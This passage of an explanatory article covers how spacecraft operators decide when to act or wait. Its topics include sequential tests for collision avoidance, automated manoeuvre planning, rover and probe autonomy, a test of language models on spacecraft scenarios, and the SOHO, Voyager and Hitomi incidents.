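When the test dismisses a conjunction, the observations were at least *A* times as likely for a safe conjunction as for a collision. The rate at which it dismisses safe conjunctions must therefore be at least *A* times the rate at which it dismisses real collisions. These rates are 1 − α and β, so *A* can be no larger than (1 − α)/β. The same argument gives *B*. The actual error rates can differ a little from the targets because the last observation usually moves the ratio past a limit. At most one of the two rates can exceed its target, and only slightly when both targets are small.

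Operators can also write the limits as collision probabilities. They should manoeuvre if

$$P_k \ge \frac{(1-\beta)P_0}{\alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)P_0}$$

and dismiss the warning if

$$P_k < \frac{\beta P_0}{1-\alpha-(1-\alpha-\beta)P_0}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a collision is 1 in a million, the target false-alarm rate is 5% and the target missed-detection rate is 0.1%. Then *A* is 950 and *B* is about 0.05. Operators should manoeuvre if the odds of a collision have risen about twentyfold, to 2 in 100,000, and dismiss the warning if they have fallen to about 1 in a billion.

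The twentyfold rise follows from the 5% target. If a probability estimate is accurate on average, it can rise to twenty times its starting value in at most one case in twenty. If it did so more often, its average would be higher than the starting value.

With these limits, the first warning in the example, at 1 in 80,000, leads to another observation. Sunday's figure of 1 in 20,000 is above the upper limit, so the test ends that day with a decision to manoeuvre, five days early. Carpenter and Markley note that operators may lose little by waiting for all the measurements anyway. The test sets how much evidence operators need, but it does not account for fuel or the next pass, which an optimal-stopping calculation can include.

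### If the test is still undecided

Wald's test always reaches a decision if there are enough observations, but operators must decide before the conjunction. Carpenter and Markley advise them to manoeuvre if the test is still undecided by then, which increases the number of false alarms.

A simulation of the test used a million conjunctions based on conditions at the International Space Station in the 1990s, with a prior collision probability of 0.31%. The simulated operators received new predictions from three days to eight hours before the closest approach. They dismissed warnings when the collision probability was below 1 in 10,000 and manoeuvred when it was above 1 in 100. The test missed 23 of 3,084 collisions and raised false alarms in 26% of the safe conjunctions. It was undecided in 62,337 cases, including 91 collisions. Moving the station in every undecided case raised the false-alarm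 rate to 32%.

The advice makes sense for these simulations, since about 1 in 685 of the undecided cases was a collision, far above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. It makes much less sense when the prior probability is 1 in a million. The undecided range then runs from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 50,000, so operators following the advice would move a satellite even when the collision risk was 1 in 100 million.

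Carpenter and Markley's test treats a conjunction as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. Hejduk and colleagues at NASA would instead assume it is safe and require evidence before moving the satellite, because nearly all conjunctions are harmless and every manoeuvre carries some risk.

Operators can also misread the term "false-alarm rate". A rate of 5% means that 5% of safe conjunctions lead to a manoeuvre, not that 5% of manoeuvres are unnecessary. Carpenter and Markley calculate that, at this rate and with a prior collision probability of 1 in a million, a million conjunctions would produce about 50,000 alarms, of which typically only one would be real. In their space station simulation, about 99% of the alarms were false. Yet they once describe their 29% false-alarm target for that case as the chance that a manoeuvre was unnecessary, the confusion they warn about elsewhere in the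 paper.

The test also depends heavily on the prior probability, which nobody can measure directly. Analysts can estimate it by counting how many catalogued objects normally pass near a given orbit. If they raise their estimate tenfold, both limits rise by about the same factor. Operators who think collisions are more common in their orbit would therefore wait for a higher current probability before moving. This keeps the false-alarm rate fixed, but it is an odd way to protect a satellite, because a current risk of 1 in 10,000 is equally dangerous whatever the prior estimate was.

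Carpenter and Markley suggest using a high estimate for the upper limit and a low one for the lower limit, which leaves more cases undecided. Their test requires each new probability to include all the earlier tracking data, and it does not apply if random disturbances could turn a miss into a collision. NASA mentions the test among several methods that are generally more cautious than the single threshold, but it still recommends the single threshold.

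### Can software choose a better moment?

Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, tried to account for fuel use, which Wald's test leaves out. Their Markov decision process covers the last seven days before a conjunction in 21 steps of about eight hours. At each step, the software either orders the manoeuvre or waits for the next message, based on the predicted distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its orbit and whether the satellite has already moved.

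The data came from a public competition ESA ran in 2019 and contained 161,124 conjunction messages about 11,155 events. Only 3% of the events were high-risk, so the researchers used the patterns in these messages to generate artificial conjunctions for training. They trained a small neural network by trial and error to keep a combined penalty for fuel and collision risk low, with risk counting three times as much as fuel. They compared the network with a simple rule of always deciding 24 hours before the closest approach.

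| Events | Method | Total fuel | Average per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Trained software | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Artificial | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Trained software | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

The software used less fuel per manoeuvre in both tests because it moved the satellite earlier, but it also made more manoeuvres. For the historical events, the rounded totals imply about 230 manoeuvres, compared with about 130 under the 24-hour rule, and the extra manoeuvres used more fuel than the software saved by moving earlier. The historical result is the better guide to real operations because the software had trained on artificial events much like those in the other test.

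The fuel savings are also small. Ferrara and colleagues cite about 27 manoeuvres per Starlink satellite in 2024. At that rate, saving 2.5 g per manoeuvre would save the 300 kg satellite in their model about 70 g a year. For many operators, the staff time and observations lost to an unnecessary manoeuvre will matter more than the fuel.

The results on safety are mixed. According to the paper's abstract, the software protects against collisions at least as well as the 24-hour rule. In one set of tests, however, it moved the satellite less often than the rule did in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones. The paper describes not moving in a high-risk case as the worst outcome.

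The model assumes circular orbits, ignores air resistance and the Earth's uneven gravity, and allows burns only along the direction of travel. Its satellites have powerful chemical engines that change their speed instantly, although most real low-orbit satellites use weaker thrusters. They can also stay away from their working orbits for long periods, and their new paths never create new conjunctions. The model also assumes that the predicted distance and its uncertainty change independently, which is unlikely because both come from the same tracking.

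The fuel comparison also favours early manoeuvres by assuming the same shift along the orbit for every manoeuvre, although an early one normally has to allow for more uncertainty. When Ferrara and colleagues calculated the shift separately for each event, the software still used less fuel on artificial conjunctions than the rule did. They did not report this comparison for historical conjunctions.

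### Constellations that manoeuvre by themselves

Teams of people cannot examine every predicted close approach involving a large constellation. SpaceX (2026) reports on its Starlink satellites to the US communications regulator every six months. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day, up from 148,696 in the previous half-year, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Eighteen months earlier, the half-yearly figure was 50,666, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025).

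These counts are a poor measure of how many collisions the satellites avoided, because the number of manoeuvres depends on the threshold and the size of the fleet as well as on the traffic. If the average risk was 1 in 100,000, the year's roughly 355,000 manoeuvres prevented three or four collisions. If it was 1 in a million, manoeuvring at that rate would prevent about one every three years. A team with one satellite can reasonably ignore risks this small, but they add up across a fleet that has hundreds of thousands of such encounters a year.

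An automated satellite can manoeuvre without waiting for a person to decide, but other operators still need warning. Screening takes place every eight hours, and a planned path that just misses one round may wait up to 16 hours for a result. NASA therefore asks operators of automated satellites to announce each manoeuvre at least 16 hours ahead and to carry it out as announced unless safety requires a change. Ground controllers must also be able to pause or cancel the manoeuvre.

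Having to announce a satellite's plan the day before a close approach makes it harder to use the newest tracking data, even if the satellite can decide whether to move just an hour before. The notice matters most when the other object is a working satellite, since debris cannot maneuver. NASA and industry are developing a service that would screen new paths almost immediately and help two operators agree on which satellite should move.

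### Finding a way to decide later

ESA's Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM) project aims to reduce the work of collision avoidance and the number of false alarms. Part of it addresses the problem the team in the example faced on Friday, when better tracking arrived between passes. GMV (2024), a Spanish company working on the project, says that operators already wait as long as they can before ordering a manoeuvre, but that their last passes may come hours before the encounter.

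ESA chose a group led by Astroscale, a satellite-servicing company, to study ways of sending commands to satellites closer to the time of a predicted collision. The options include adding ground stations, relaying commands through other satellites, and using Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Klaus Merz, who coordinates CREAM, says that if operators were guaranteed late access to a satellite, they could get involved later and there would be fewer false alarms.

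Galileo satellites already broadcast short return messages to people who have activated a distress beacon. GMV proposes using the same service to reach satellites that carry a suitable navigation receiver. Such a link would be available continuously.

With it, the team in the example could have loaded the manoeuvre during the 09:50 pass and left it inactive. After the noon update, the team would not have sent the message to start the burn. If the update had confirmed the danger, the team could have started the burn as late as 17:00, but would have needed about three times the speed change needed in the morning. The team could also have submitted both possible paths for screening beforehand.

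The team would have to choose what happens if the message is lost. A lost command could lead to a collision if the satellite moves only when told to, while a lost cancellation leads to an unnecessary manoeuvre if the satellite moves by default. Operators who consider a collision 10,000 times worse than a manoeuvre should usually prefer to have the satellite move by default when the risk is still above their threshold at the last ordinary pass.

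CREAM began in 2020, and its most recent tests have been on the ground. In August 2025, ESA's *CREAM* (2025) reported that engineers were combining the prototype's parts into one system. The prototype could already issue alerts, help operators coordinate and design avoidance manoeuvres for ground teams to send. If two operators rejected its proposed solution, it could refer them to a mediation service. ESA was about to extend the trials to more users and was preparing to demonstrate the software in orbit, both aboard other missions and on one dedicated mission. The report did not say how many false alarms the prototype had prevented.

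## Which decisions can be handed over before contact is lost?

In the collision example, the operators had to choose in advance what the satellite would do if the final message never arrived. They delegated authority on a small scale by writing their decision down as a rule.

A complete rule has five parts. The operators with the overheating battery could write theirs like this:

| Part of the rule | For the overheating battery |
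|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the battery below 45 °C |
| Permitted action | Switch off the main instrument |
| Limits | Leave everything else on, and do not restart the instrument without a command |
| Evidence required | Two temperature sensors both read above 40 °C |
| If the evidence is missing | Switch the instrument off if a sensor fails or the two differ by more than 5 °C |

The last line is easy to leave out. Without it, the instrument would keep running after a sensor failed, however hot the battery became, because the two readings could never agree. Switching the instrument off is a sensible default if half a day of observations is worth much less than the battery.

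Eurasia Review suggests that a rule should also name any reserves the machine must not use and any decisions that need fresh approval. A rover that loses track of its position and then works it out again can continue along the approved route, but it is still not allowed to enter an area whose hazards nobody has assessed. Limits can also be too tight. A rare geological event may end before anyone on Earth can approve observing it, so operators have to permit some kinds of unplanned observation beforehand.

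The default has to suit the phase of the mission. A rover can usually stop, and a spacecraft in orbit can enter safe mode, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere has to keep steering.

### Backing away from an asteroid

NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe took a sample from the asteroid Bennu on 20 October 2020 by touching the surface with a robotic arm for a few seconds and then backing away. The last 50 m of the descent took about ten minutes, but a radio signal took more than 15 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody on Earth could have seen a problem during those 50 m and stopped the probe in time.

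Burns and Lauretta (2025), who led the mission, recall in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* that the asteroid Bennu was rougher than expected. Engineers had designed the probe to touch down within 25 m of a chosen point because measurements from Earth suggested wide areas of fine, beach-like material. When the probe arrived in 2018, it photographed boulders everywhere. The largest hazard-free areas had a radius of only 4 m, although *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, by Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, gives 8 m. The navigation team improved its models until nearly all simulated touchdowns at the chosen site fell within about 8 m of the target, but some of the simulated touchdowns were still on dangerous ground. The probe could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and strike a boulder as it left.

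The engineers therefore added software that could abort the descent. On the way down, it compared camera images with a catalogue of surface features to estimate the probe's position and speed. At a height of 5 m, it predicted where the arm would touch and how uncertain that prediction was. It then compared the prediction with a map of hazards. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density for contact at point *x*, and *H* is the hazardous part of the map, the probability of unsafe contact is

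$$p = \int_H f(x)\,dx$$

If *p* was above a threshold, the probe would fire its thrusters and leave. Otherwise it would keep falling and touch the surface about a minute later, according to the OSIRIS-REx mission's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020).

In planning, Berry and colleagues chose each site's threshold so that the overall chance of unsafe contact would be 0.5%, half of what the mission allowed. The 0.5% is an average over all the descents the probe might make, so the threshold for a single descent could be higher. For example, the overall chance would be 0.5% if nine descents in ten headed for ground with no hazards and one in ten had a 5% chance of unsafe contact. The team planned to set the final value shortly before the attempt.

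Burns and Lauretta estimated the chance of an abort at less than 8% at Nightingale, the site the team chose, and about a tenth of that at Osprey, the backup. Subtracting the chances of an abort and of unsafe contact leaves a chance of safe touchdown of at least 91.5% at Nightingale and about 99% at Osprey. The calculation left out rocks that could damage the sampling head.

Most of the mission's advisory board still preferred Nightingale because it had more fine material to collect. An abort would cause a delay, but the probe could make up to three attempts, while a damaged probe might never return. The software therefore let people choose from more sites. Without it, they would have needed a safe area as large as the whole spread of possible touchdowns, and Bennu may not have had one.

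The team rehearsed the descent twice and delayed its formal decision to go ahead until the first rehearsal had shown that the software could recognize the surface. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, reports that the probe passed the 5 m check and touched down within 1 m of its target. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* notes that no spacecraft had previously used natural landmarks to guide itself to a surface in this way. The flight is good evidence that the navigation worked, but a single descent is little evidence of whether the abort chance estimated from simulations was right.

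### What Mars rovers decide for themselves

NASA's Mars rovers have made delegated decisions for years, so there is evidence about how well this works. Scientists specify the kind of rock they want, and software called AEGIS looks for it in the rover's latest pictures, so the rover can take a measurement before anyone on Earth has seen the place. A poor choice usually wastes one measurement. Curiosity's team reported in 2017 that AEGIS had picked the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without it.

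Perseverance's team leaves most of the detailed steering to the rover, even though a bad driving decision could end the mission. Its engineers reported in 2023 that the navigation software had assessed 88% of the 17.7 km Perseverance covered in its first Martian year, and that the rover had driven as far as 700 m without human review. Opportunity, an earlier rover, drove 2.4 km with this kind of software in 14 years. These figures show how much the team relies on the software, but not how far Perseverance would have gone if people had planned every metre.

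Perseverance can now also find its own position by comparing its pictures with maps made from orbit, with an accuracy of about 25 cm according to NASA. Position errors build up as the wheels slip, and a rover whose position is too uncertain may have to stop early and wait for a correction from Earth.

Onboard scheduling recovers time that a fixed timetable wastes. When a task scheduled for an hour takes only 40 minutes, a rover on a fixed timetable sits idle for the remaining 20. A rover with its own scheduler can start the next task or sleep to save power. The gain depends on how cautious the original time estimates were. NASA designed software of this kind for Perseverance. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues apply the idea to an imaginary Neptune mission in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*. If the camera resets during a flyby, the software drops low-priority targets and keeps those that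 the spacecraft will never see again.

For two Perseverance drives in December 2025, of 210 m and 246 m, a generative AI model on Earth proposed points along the route. The model had no authority over the rover, and engineers checked the plan on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, before sending it. A model used this way can shorten the preparation time *P* in the scheduling formula, but it cannot help a rover respond to something unexpected after the commands arrive.

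### Choosing the next measurement at Enceladus

Saturn's moon Enceladus sprays ice from an underground ocean into space. A proposed NASA mission, the Enceladus Orbilander, would collect some of this ice and test it for signs of life with six instruments. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Kim, Warner and colleagues, 2025) presents software designed to decide which instrument to use next, when to collect more ice and when to conclude whether the ice contains signs of life.

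They argue that this cannot wait for a response from Earth, because signs of life such as cell membranes can degrade within hours to days. The argument is weaker than it was for Bennu, because a signal takes less than three hours to reach Saturn and return, so operators could sometimes answer in time. But the spacecraft's 12-hour orbit would limit its contact windows, and each sample could require a series of decisions.

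The software uses a partially observable Markov decision process, an MDP in which the true state is hidden and decisions rely on probabilities. Suppose the software estimates a 10% chance of life in a sample, and the microscope then reports a membrane. If the microscope reports one for 90% of samples with life and 10% of samples without, the chance rises to 50%. The software then uses a table to look up the best action for that probability and the amount of ice it has left. Kim and colleagues calculate the whole table in advance, so people can check every entry before launch.

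A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how the table balances avoiding wrong verdicts against conserving the sample. A wrong verdict carries a penalty of λ, and each measurement carries a penalty of 1 − λ multiplied by the share of the sample chamber it uses. One instrument, a nanopore sequencer, uses 89% of a full chamber, while the other five together use 13%. With λ at 0.72, running the sequencer carries a penalty of about 0.25, so it is worth using only if it reduces the chance of a wrong verdict by more than about 35 percentage points. With λ at 0.935, a reduction of about 6 percentage points is enough.

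The baseline was the mission's existing plan, which is to fill the chamber, run all six instruments and give a verdict only if the result is clear enough. The researchers simulated each policy 10,000 times, with ice arriving either slowly or quickly.

| Policy | Missed life, slow | False detection, slow | Missed life, fast | False detection, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plan | 72.4% | 68.9% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
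| New planner, λ = 0.72 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 12.9% | 18.6% |
| New planner, λ = 0.935 | 59.4% | 59.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |

The paper's reported error reduction of nearly 40% is the difference in percentage points when ice arrives slowly. In relative terms, the planner cut errors by more than half.

However, the existing plan was wrong about 70% of the time in both directions, which is strange because a coin toss would be wrong only 50% of the time. One possible explanation is that the simulation stopped after 200 steps and counted runs without a verdict as errors. This would also explain why the more cautious version of the planner improved so much when ice arrived quickly. The paper does not report how such runs were scored. If this explanation is right, part of the planner's advantage comes from reaching a verdict sooner.

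Inspecting the table shows that with λ at 0.72, the software often gives a verdict while it still has enough ice for more tests, which Kim and colleagues admit is not intuitive. They think the version with λ at 0.935 would suit a mission better, although it makes more errors overall. Both versions treat a false claim of life as no worse than a missed detection, and many scientists would probably disagree with that.

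All these results come from simulation. Nobody has measured biological material from an icy moon, so the researchers based the planner's probabilities on existing research and expert judgement. They tested the planner on samples generated from nearly the same probabilities, so the results show that it works if those probabilities are right, but not how well it would work if they are wrong.

### Asking a language model

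Kim and colleagues' table covers only the situations its designers included. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can at least produce an answer to a problem nobody programmed it to solve. De Curtò and colleagues tested whether such models could advise a spacecraft when it cannot wait for instructions from Earth.

The ten scenarios included a failing power supply on Titan and a drifting clock in a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter. Each scenario gave the model numbers about the problem and a fixed list of actions. Three models each answered every scenario six times, three of those times at a setting that makes answers less variable. The researchers scored each model's majority answer from those three runs.

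Llama-3.3-70B chose the right action in eight of the ten scenarios, Qwen3-A22B in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five. Ten scenarios are too few to rank the three models reliably, because a model that scores eight out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

A simple rule used for comparison, which always picked the most cautious action, scored zero, and the paper presents this as evidence that the models add something useful. The zero also means that the most cautious action was never right in the ten scenarios. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would recognize when it should stop and wait, and a model could have done well just by being reckless.

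The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. It averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong, although their average score was only 63%. The paper gives the same two values for all three models, so they are probably combined figures, and one model may have been better calibrated than the others. On these results, operators could not safely use a rule such as "act if confidence is above 0.8, otherwise wait for Earth". OSIRIS-REx could use a probability as its trigger because engineers had calculated that probability from known navigation errors and checked the navigation in rehearsals.

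The paper recommends taking a majority vote instead of relying on confidence. This helps if the errors vary, but the models nearly always repeated the same answer. In the clock scenario, two of the three models chose to correct the drift immediately, with a confidence of 0.92, so a vote among the three would also have been wrong. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because correcting it would have taken eight minutes and lost more science than it saved. DeepSeek consistently chose to continue full science on Titan with 10% too little power.

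The models answered in just under two seconds on average, which the paper describes as fast enough for use on a spacecraft. However, they ran in a commercial data centre, so this timing is weak evidence of their speed on a flight computer. Newer models may well be more accurate, but a spacecraft team would still need to know when to trust them.

### When something unforeseen happens

The main objection to delegating decisions is that people write the rules before they know what will happen. For example, the OSIRIS-REx team agreed before the descent to lean towards storing the sample in the return capsule if its measured mass was above 80 g. The probe had to spin with its arm extended to measure the mass, and the measurement had a typical error of 15 g. A reading of 80 g therefore meant about a 90% chance that the probe had collected the required 60 g.

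Two days after OSIRIS-REx touched down on the asteroid Bennu, pictures showed pieces of the sample drifting away. A rock had wedged open the flap that should have kept them in, which had never happened in ground tests. The plan was to spin the probe next to measure the sample's mass, and a probe carrying out that plan by itself would have spun and thrown out more of the sample. Mission leaders cancelled the measurement and stored the sample as soon as they could, and the capsule brought 121.6 g back to Earth.

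But leaving a problem until the next contact is also a rule, and it fails whenever the damage happens first. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of destroying a satellite in each hour, as in the valve example. An automatic response cures the fault 88% of the time and destroys the satellite the other 12%, because the fault is not the one engineers designed it for. Operators always cure the fault once they are in contact. Waiting then loses the satellite about 8% of the time over a 95-minute gap and 54% over a 15-hour silence, so waiting is better for the short gap and the automatic response is far better for the long one. The two are equally risky when the gap is about two and a half hours.

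Operators can therefore give a satellite authority to act during the 15-hour silence and withdraw it for shorter ones. Nobody knows the true value of the 12% figure, because engineers cannot count situations they did not foresee. This uncertainty matters much less when the next contact is many hours away. Over the 15-hour silence, the automatic response could destroy the satellite half the time and still be slightly better than waiting. Over a 95-minute gap, it would have to succeed more than 92% of the time to be worth using.

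The choice of action matters as much as the quality of the prediction. Backing away from Bennu was a good default because it would have worked for many kinds of trouble, including unforeseen ones, and left another attempt possible. Declaring a sample lifeless after using it all up is much harder to correct. OSIRIS-REx's team kept the decision about storing the sample for itself because it expected to have days to decide.

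### Checking the decisions afterwards

When contact returns, operators have to work out what the system did and what state it is in. This can be difficult because a fault may be harder to notice when the software has worked around it well. Suppose a camera resets while a spacecraft is mapping a moon, and the software rearranges the remaining pictures to fill most of the gap. The scientists receive a nearly complete map, and the engineers may not notice that the camera is starting to fail.

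Castano and colleagues propose starting the review before the commands leave Earth. One team ranks its goals, simulates many ways the mission could go, groups similar outcomes and adjusts the goals if any outcomes are unacceptable. After contact returns, a second team compares what happened with those goals, the condition of the spacecraft and what the software had detected around it. The researchers tried mock-ups of the tools for this process with spacecraft operators and scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

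Reviewers should judge a decision by the information the system had at the time. If OSIRIS-REx had backed away from ground that later turned out to be safe, it could still have followed its rule correctly. Several such aborts in a row would suggest that the threshold was too strict or that the map was wrong.

Operators also need to check commands already in transit, which may be out of date when they arrive. Eurasia Review recommends that, before any important new command takes effect, ground control and the spacecraft establish which earlier commands ran, which permissions have expired and whether old instructions conflict with what the spacecraft has done since.

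To make this possible, the spacecraft has to record which rule it applied, which software version was running, and its sensor readings and reserves at the time. For the overheating battery, this would take a few lines of telemetry. For a descent like OSIRIS-REx's, a full record would include the images behind each position estimate, and the operators might need several passes to receive it.

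## What do past missions show about intervening too soon or waiting too long?

The operators in the valve example knew how likely a fault was and what they would lose by applying the remedy. Real operators rarely know either, and are sometimes wrong about which part has failed. In the five missions below, some teams acted quickly, some waited, and one had no chance to choose. The useful questions for each mission are what the operators knew, what they stood to lose by waiting, what they did, and what happened next.

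### A hurried recovery

SOHO is a solar observatory that ESA built and NASA operates. It is about 1.5 million km from Earth. A radio signal reaches it in five seconds, so its operators could see the effect of a command almost at once. They still lost the spacecraft on the night of 24 June 1998, about five and a half hours after the first sign of trouble.

SOHO had three gyroscopes, sensors that measured how fast it was rolling around the line to the Sun. Safe mode relied on gyro A to control the roll. Gyro B triggered safe mode if it detected excessive roll, and gyro C supplied readings to the main computer. Gyros wear out, so the operators had changed their command sequences to stop gyro A when they did not need it.

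According to the joint NASA/ESA investigation report (1998), one of the new sequences left out an instruction to restart gyro A whenever the spacecraft entered safe mode. An error in another sequence left gyro B on a setting that made its roll readings 20 times too high. The report's timeline of what happened next is in the operators' local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | Gyro B's false reading triggers safe mode |
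| 9:25 p.m. | The team begins the recovery |
| 9:52 p.m. | The team corrects gyro B's setting |
| 10:16 p.m. | The team commands SOHO out of safe mode, using gyro A to sense roll |
| 10:34 p.m. | The thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft |
| 10:35 p.m. | Gyro B detects the spin and triggers safe mode again |
| 11:53 p.m. | The team switches off gyro B |
| 12:11 a.m. | The team commands SOHO out of safe mode again, still using gyro A |
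| 12:35 a.m. | The thrusters begin to spin the spacecraft again |
| 12:38 a.m. | SOHO enters safe mode a third time |
| 12:44 a.m. | Telemetry stops |

The team had found the error in gyro B's setting, but nobody noticed that gyro A had stopped.

The thrusters fired because of a routine correction. A working gyro gives a small false reading even when the spacecraft is still, and the computer subtracts it. For gyro A, this correction was about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. But gyro A was stopped and read zero, so after the subtraction the computer calculated that SOHO was rolling very slowly. In 14 minutes the calculated roll reached about 0.14 degrees, and the thrusters fired to remove it. They kept firing because gyro A still read zero however much the spacecraft rolled.

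After the second safe-mode entry, the operators knew that gyro A showed no roll and gyro B showed a changing roll. They quickly decided that gyro B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the protection that had just stopped the spin. They then repeated the recovery that had failed an hour and a half earlier. This time the spin grew until safe mode could no longer control it.

The SOHO team could have found out which gyro was right. The spacecraft had stored its last three sets of telemetry from before each safe-mode entry, and the team's instructions were to read them and confirm that gyro A was spinning before starting a recovery. The old control room could not display this data conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. A new control room could, but the team moved out of it four minutes after the first safe-mode entry. The NASA/ESA board concluded that checking gyro A at any point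 in the emergency would have prevented the loss.

SOHO's safe mode was supposed to keep the spacecraft safe for at least 48 hours, but it is less certain that it would have done so that night, because safe mode needed gyro A. After SOHO entered safe mode the second time, its solar panels still faced the Sun and its power and temperature were normal, but it was already rolling.

A later fault suggests that the team did have time. SOHO's last working gyro failed on 21 December 1998, and the spacecraft stayed in safe mode until 30 January while people on the ground controlled its roll (Vandenbussche, *SOHO's Recovery*). But those operators knew that they had no gyros. Operators who were watching the roll in June probably did have two days, but nobody knows how long SOHO would have lasted unattended.

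The team should have left gyro B on even if they were confident it was faulty. Gyro B was working, and after they switched it off, SOHO took 92 days to return to normal operation. If leaving a faulty gyro on would have caused one more false alarm and lost half a day of science, the team needed to be more than 99.4% sure that gyro B was faulty before switching it off. The 92 days are known only in hindsight, but permanently losing SOHO was the more likely result that night, which would make the required confidence even higher.

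The contact schedule contributed to the hurry. The team had planned to calibrate the gyros a day before the next manoeuvre, as it had done before. A scheduling problem on the Deep Space Network forced it to do both on the same day, so it used the faulty sequence for the first time. The next five days were also full of work, with no spare time. During the emergency, one of the few engineers who knew the spacecraft well was also dealing with a disagreement between two simulators and a request from an instrument team.

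### Getting SOHO back

The recovery was much slower and more careful. At first the team thought it was picking up a weak signal, but the signal was spurious. Calculations then showed that SOHO's solar panels would gradually turn towards the Sun and, after about 90 days, would face it for half of each rotation. They also showed that the spacecraft would stay near its normal orbit until mid-November, which gave the team a deadline that was still months away.

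Radar found SOHO on 23 July, turning about once a minute, and a radio signal came back on 3 August. To get the first telemetry, the team spent ten hours repeating a single command that kept a battery charger on. At least 48 kg of the 200 kg of fuel had frozen. Vandenbussche reports that thawing the tank took 275 hours of heating, which the team had to interrupt three times to recharge the batteries.

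On 9 September, the team abandoned an attempt to stop SOHO's rotation. A week later, the team slowed the rotation in small steps, checking the results before continuing, and turned the spacecraft back to the Sun. SOHO returned to normal operation on 25 September. All 12 instruments survived, but two of the three gyros failed.

### Trying early with a reset in reserve

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion km away, and its operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) could not reach it in the usual way or receive its data. But they knew what had gone wrong, and that Voyager 2 corrects its own pointing several times a year, with the next correction due on 15 October.

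Several antennas working together then picked up the probe's carrier signal. It was too faint to carry data, but it showed that Voyager 2 was still operating. The team decided to send a high-power command in the hope that the probe would receive it despite the bad pointing. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) said beforehand that this might not work, in which case the team would wait for the October reset.

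The command must have left Earth at about 11:30 a.m. Eastern time on 2 August. It took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the return signal took another 18.5 hours. Data began to come in at 12:29 a.m. on 4 August, 72 days before the reset.

Waiting would probably have worked too, but the team would have lost more than two months of data. If a second fault had developed in that time, nobody could have diagnosed it or sent a command in the usual way. A failed attempt would most likely have left the probe as it was. The team would have known the result after 37 hours, with time for dozens more attempts before October.

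The reset was valuable only if the attempt could not interfere with it. Suppose the command had a 50% chance of working, for an expected gain of 36 days of data, and Voyager 2 had three years of useful life left. The attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of ending the mission was below about 3%. If the command had only a 10% chance of working, the limit would be about 0.7%. Turning the antenna back was a simple command with an expected result, so the risk was presumably well below either figure. A command to restart the probe's computers would have been harder to justify.

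### Recovery before help could arrive

Voyager 1's operators had much less information when the probe missed two scheduled contacts, on 18 and 19 October 2026. They knew only that the Deep Space Network could not detect a signal. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to investigate, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*. The mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, said the team had never seen the spacecraft do this.

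A faster response would hardly have helped. The signal that reached Earth on 20 October had left the probe on the 19th. A command sent as soon as the first contact failed would also have arrived on the 19th, at about the time the probe was transmitting again. A command sent after the second failure would have arrived a day later and might have disturbed the probe just after it had recovered.

An early command would also have made the episode harder to understand. If the signal had returned soon after a command arrived, engineers would have had to work out whether the command or the probe's own fault protection had restored it.

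The team did not know at the time how much harm waiting could do. If the antenna had been drifting steadily away from Earth, the probe would have become harder to reach each day. But the team had no diagnosis, so it could not have known which command to send, and the next scheduled contact was only a day away.

Voyager 1's engineers also waited in October 2024, leaving the main transmitter off until they could find out why it had shut down. The backup transmitter provided a much weaker link, and ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home* reports that it had not been used since 1981. SOHO's operators, by contrast, went straight back to the step that had triggered safe mode.

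### A fault that grew between contacts

Operators can choose to wait only if they know there is a decision to make. The operators of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory launched in February 2016, do not seem to have known there was one.

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, reconstructed the loss in an investigation report that May. Shortly after 3 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a new target, as planned. About an hour later, its software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software tried to correct this with the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning the opposite way, and so set the satellite rotating.

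Hitomi's fault developed slowly at first. After an hour, the spacecraft would have been about 22 degrees off target, and a team that recognized the problem could probably have corrected it. But the rotation continued for hours, and the wheels built up momentum until the software stopped using them and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

The thruster settings were wrong. Engineers had updated them on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that changed its balance, but somebody had entered values incorrectly and nobody had tested the result properly. The thrusters therefore made the satellite spin faster, and at about 10:37 a.m. it began to break apart. About six hours later, at 4:40 p.m., the operators tried to contact it and failed.

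JAXA picked up a few short signals afterwards and hoped they came from Hitomi. It later concluded that they did not, and gave up trying to recover the satellite on 28 April.

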